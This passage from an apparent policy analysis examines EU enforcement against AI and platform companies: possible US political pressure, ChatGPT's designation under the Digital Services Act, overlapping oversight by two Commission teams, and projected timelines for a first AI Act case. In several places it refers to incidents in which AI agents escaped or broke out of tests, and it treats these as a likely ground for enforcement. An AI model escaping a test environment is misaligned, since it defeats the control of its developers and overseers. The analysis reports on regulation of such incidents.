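The Commission is slow with almost everyone, so slow decisions alone are weak evidence of political influence. A political effect on the size of fines is more plausible, because the Commission publishes no method for setting them and can choose a lower figure without explaining why. It has also not fined any of the largest American technology companies under the Act. If it fines Meta a share of turnover comparable to AliExpress's, there will be much less reason to suspect political influence.

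The same pressure could affect the AI Act, because most of the leading model developers are American. The US Justice Department warned that the X fine could matter for other companies that provide digital services in the EU, and it objected to the Commission exercising authority over companies outside the EU. A developer with no European office could make that objection too.

But a case about escaped AI agents would be difficult to call censorship. The US government has asked OpenAI to delay a model and restricted the export of Anthropic's, so it can hardly argue that frontier models pose no danger. It is more likely to argue that the EU is burdening American companies in a technological race, and to threaten tariffs. Copyright and training-data cases may be more exposed to this pressure than security cases, because they would look more like a demand for American companies to pay European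 ones.

### ChatGPT and two Commission teams

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. OpenAI had reported 159.1 million monthly EU users of its search function, more than three times the threshold for designation. The Commission had hoped to finish the procedure in the first quarter, according to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a ‘Very Large Online Platform’* (2026). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, which include assessing risks to minors, elections and users' mental health (European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*).

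It is not yet clear how much of ChatGPT these duties cover, because people also use it without searching the web, for example to write letters or talk about their problems. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) report that the Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service". They think the chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. Even if it doesn't, they argue, the assessment should cover how OpenAI trained and designed the model, because the search results depend on those choices.

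OpenAI therefore answers to two Commission teams for one product. The AI Office supervises the models and, since the omnibus, ChatGPT as an AI system, while the Digital Services Act team supervises the search engine. If ChatGPT gave teenagers dangerous advice about dieting, the Digital Services Act team could ask whether OpenAI had assessed the risk to minors. The AI Office would be more interested in whether the underlying model could help someone attack a power grid.

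Because the two teams need OpenAI's consent to use each other's information, the company may have to send similar documents twice, and one team could miss a warning sign in the other's files. Outside researchers may help catch what the teams miss. The Digital Services Act, unlike the AI Act, lets approved researchers request data from OpenAI to study systemic risks, and they can publish results that both teams can read.

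OpenAI may also argue that complying with the Digital Services Act is enough. Under Recital 118 of the AI Act, the authorities should presume that a model built into a designated platform or search engine meets the corresponding duties of the AI Act, unless it poses significant systemic risks that the Digital Services Act does not cover. This presumption could help OpenAI in a dispute about election disinformation, but not in one about agents that broke out of a test, since that risk is unrelated to a search engine.

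The Commission's Digital Services Act team is investigating how the Grok chatbot works on X, while the AI Office can question xAI about the model behind it.

### A timetable for an AI Act case

The table shows a timeline for the Commission's first case under the AI Act if it moves at the pace of the three completed platform cases. It assumes the case opens in mid-December 2026, as Bloomberg's sources thought it might.

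| If the case moves as fast as | Preliminary findings | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Temu | September 2027 | July 2028 |
| X | July 2027 | December 2028 |
| AliExpress | March 2028 | April 2029 |

That gives a range from July 2028 to April 2029. The range is almost the same if we count from the first request for information instead of the opening. The three platforms were fined between 23 and 32.5 months after the first request they received. Adding those intervals to the date of the AI Office's letters, 24 August 2026, gives July 2028 to May 2029.

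Both ranges are probably somewhat optimistic because they include only cases that the Commission has finished. Meta's case is already 31 months old, and in an AI Act case at that pace, the Commission would still be issuing preliminary findings in July 2029. Commitments could end an AI Act case as early as spring 2027 if it moved as quickly as TikTok Lite, but at the pace of the other three settlements it would end between March 2028 and July 2029.

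Several things could make an AI Act case faster. OpenAI and Anthropic have published accounts of the incidents and have been answering questions for months, so the Commission already has much of the evidence. It could begin with one narrow allegation, as it did with Temu. It has fewer people to consult, since it only has to inform the AI Board. It can also give the company as little as 21 days to reply to its findings.

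There are more reasons to expect delay. Before it fines anyone, the Commission must settle whether the Act covers tests of unreleased models, a question no court has considered. It may also need to evaluate a model, using outside experts it has yet to appoint. The AI Office is small and has never run such a case, and it is unclear whether it can impose daily penalties on a company that answers slowly. American pressure might add to the delay, particularly if the decision falls during trade talks.

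A case about risk assessment therefore seems more likely to end in late 2028 or early 2029 than in the summer of 2028. A case about a missing training summary or a false answer to a request could end sooner because it needs much less technical evidence. However, the Commission has not yet fined a platform for anything so simple. If the developer then sued and the General Court took as long as it did with Zalando, the first judgment would come in late 2030 at the earliest.
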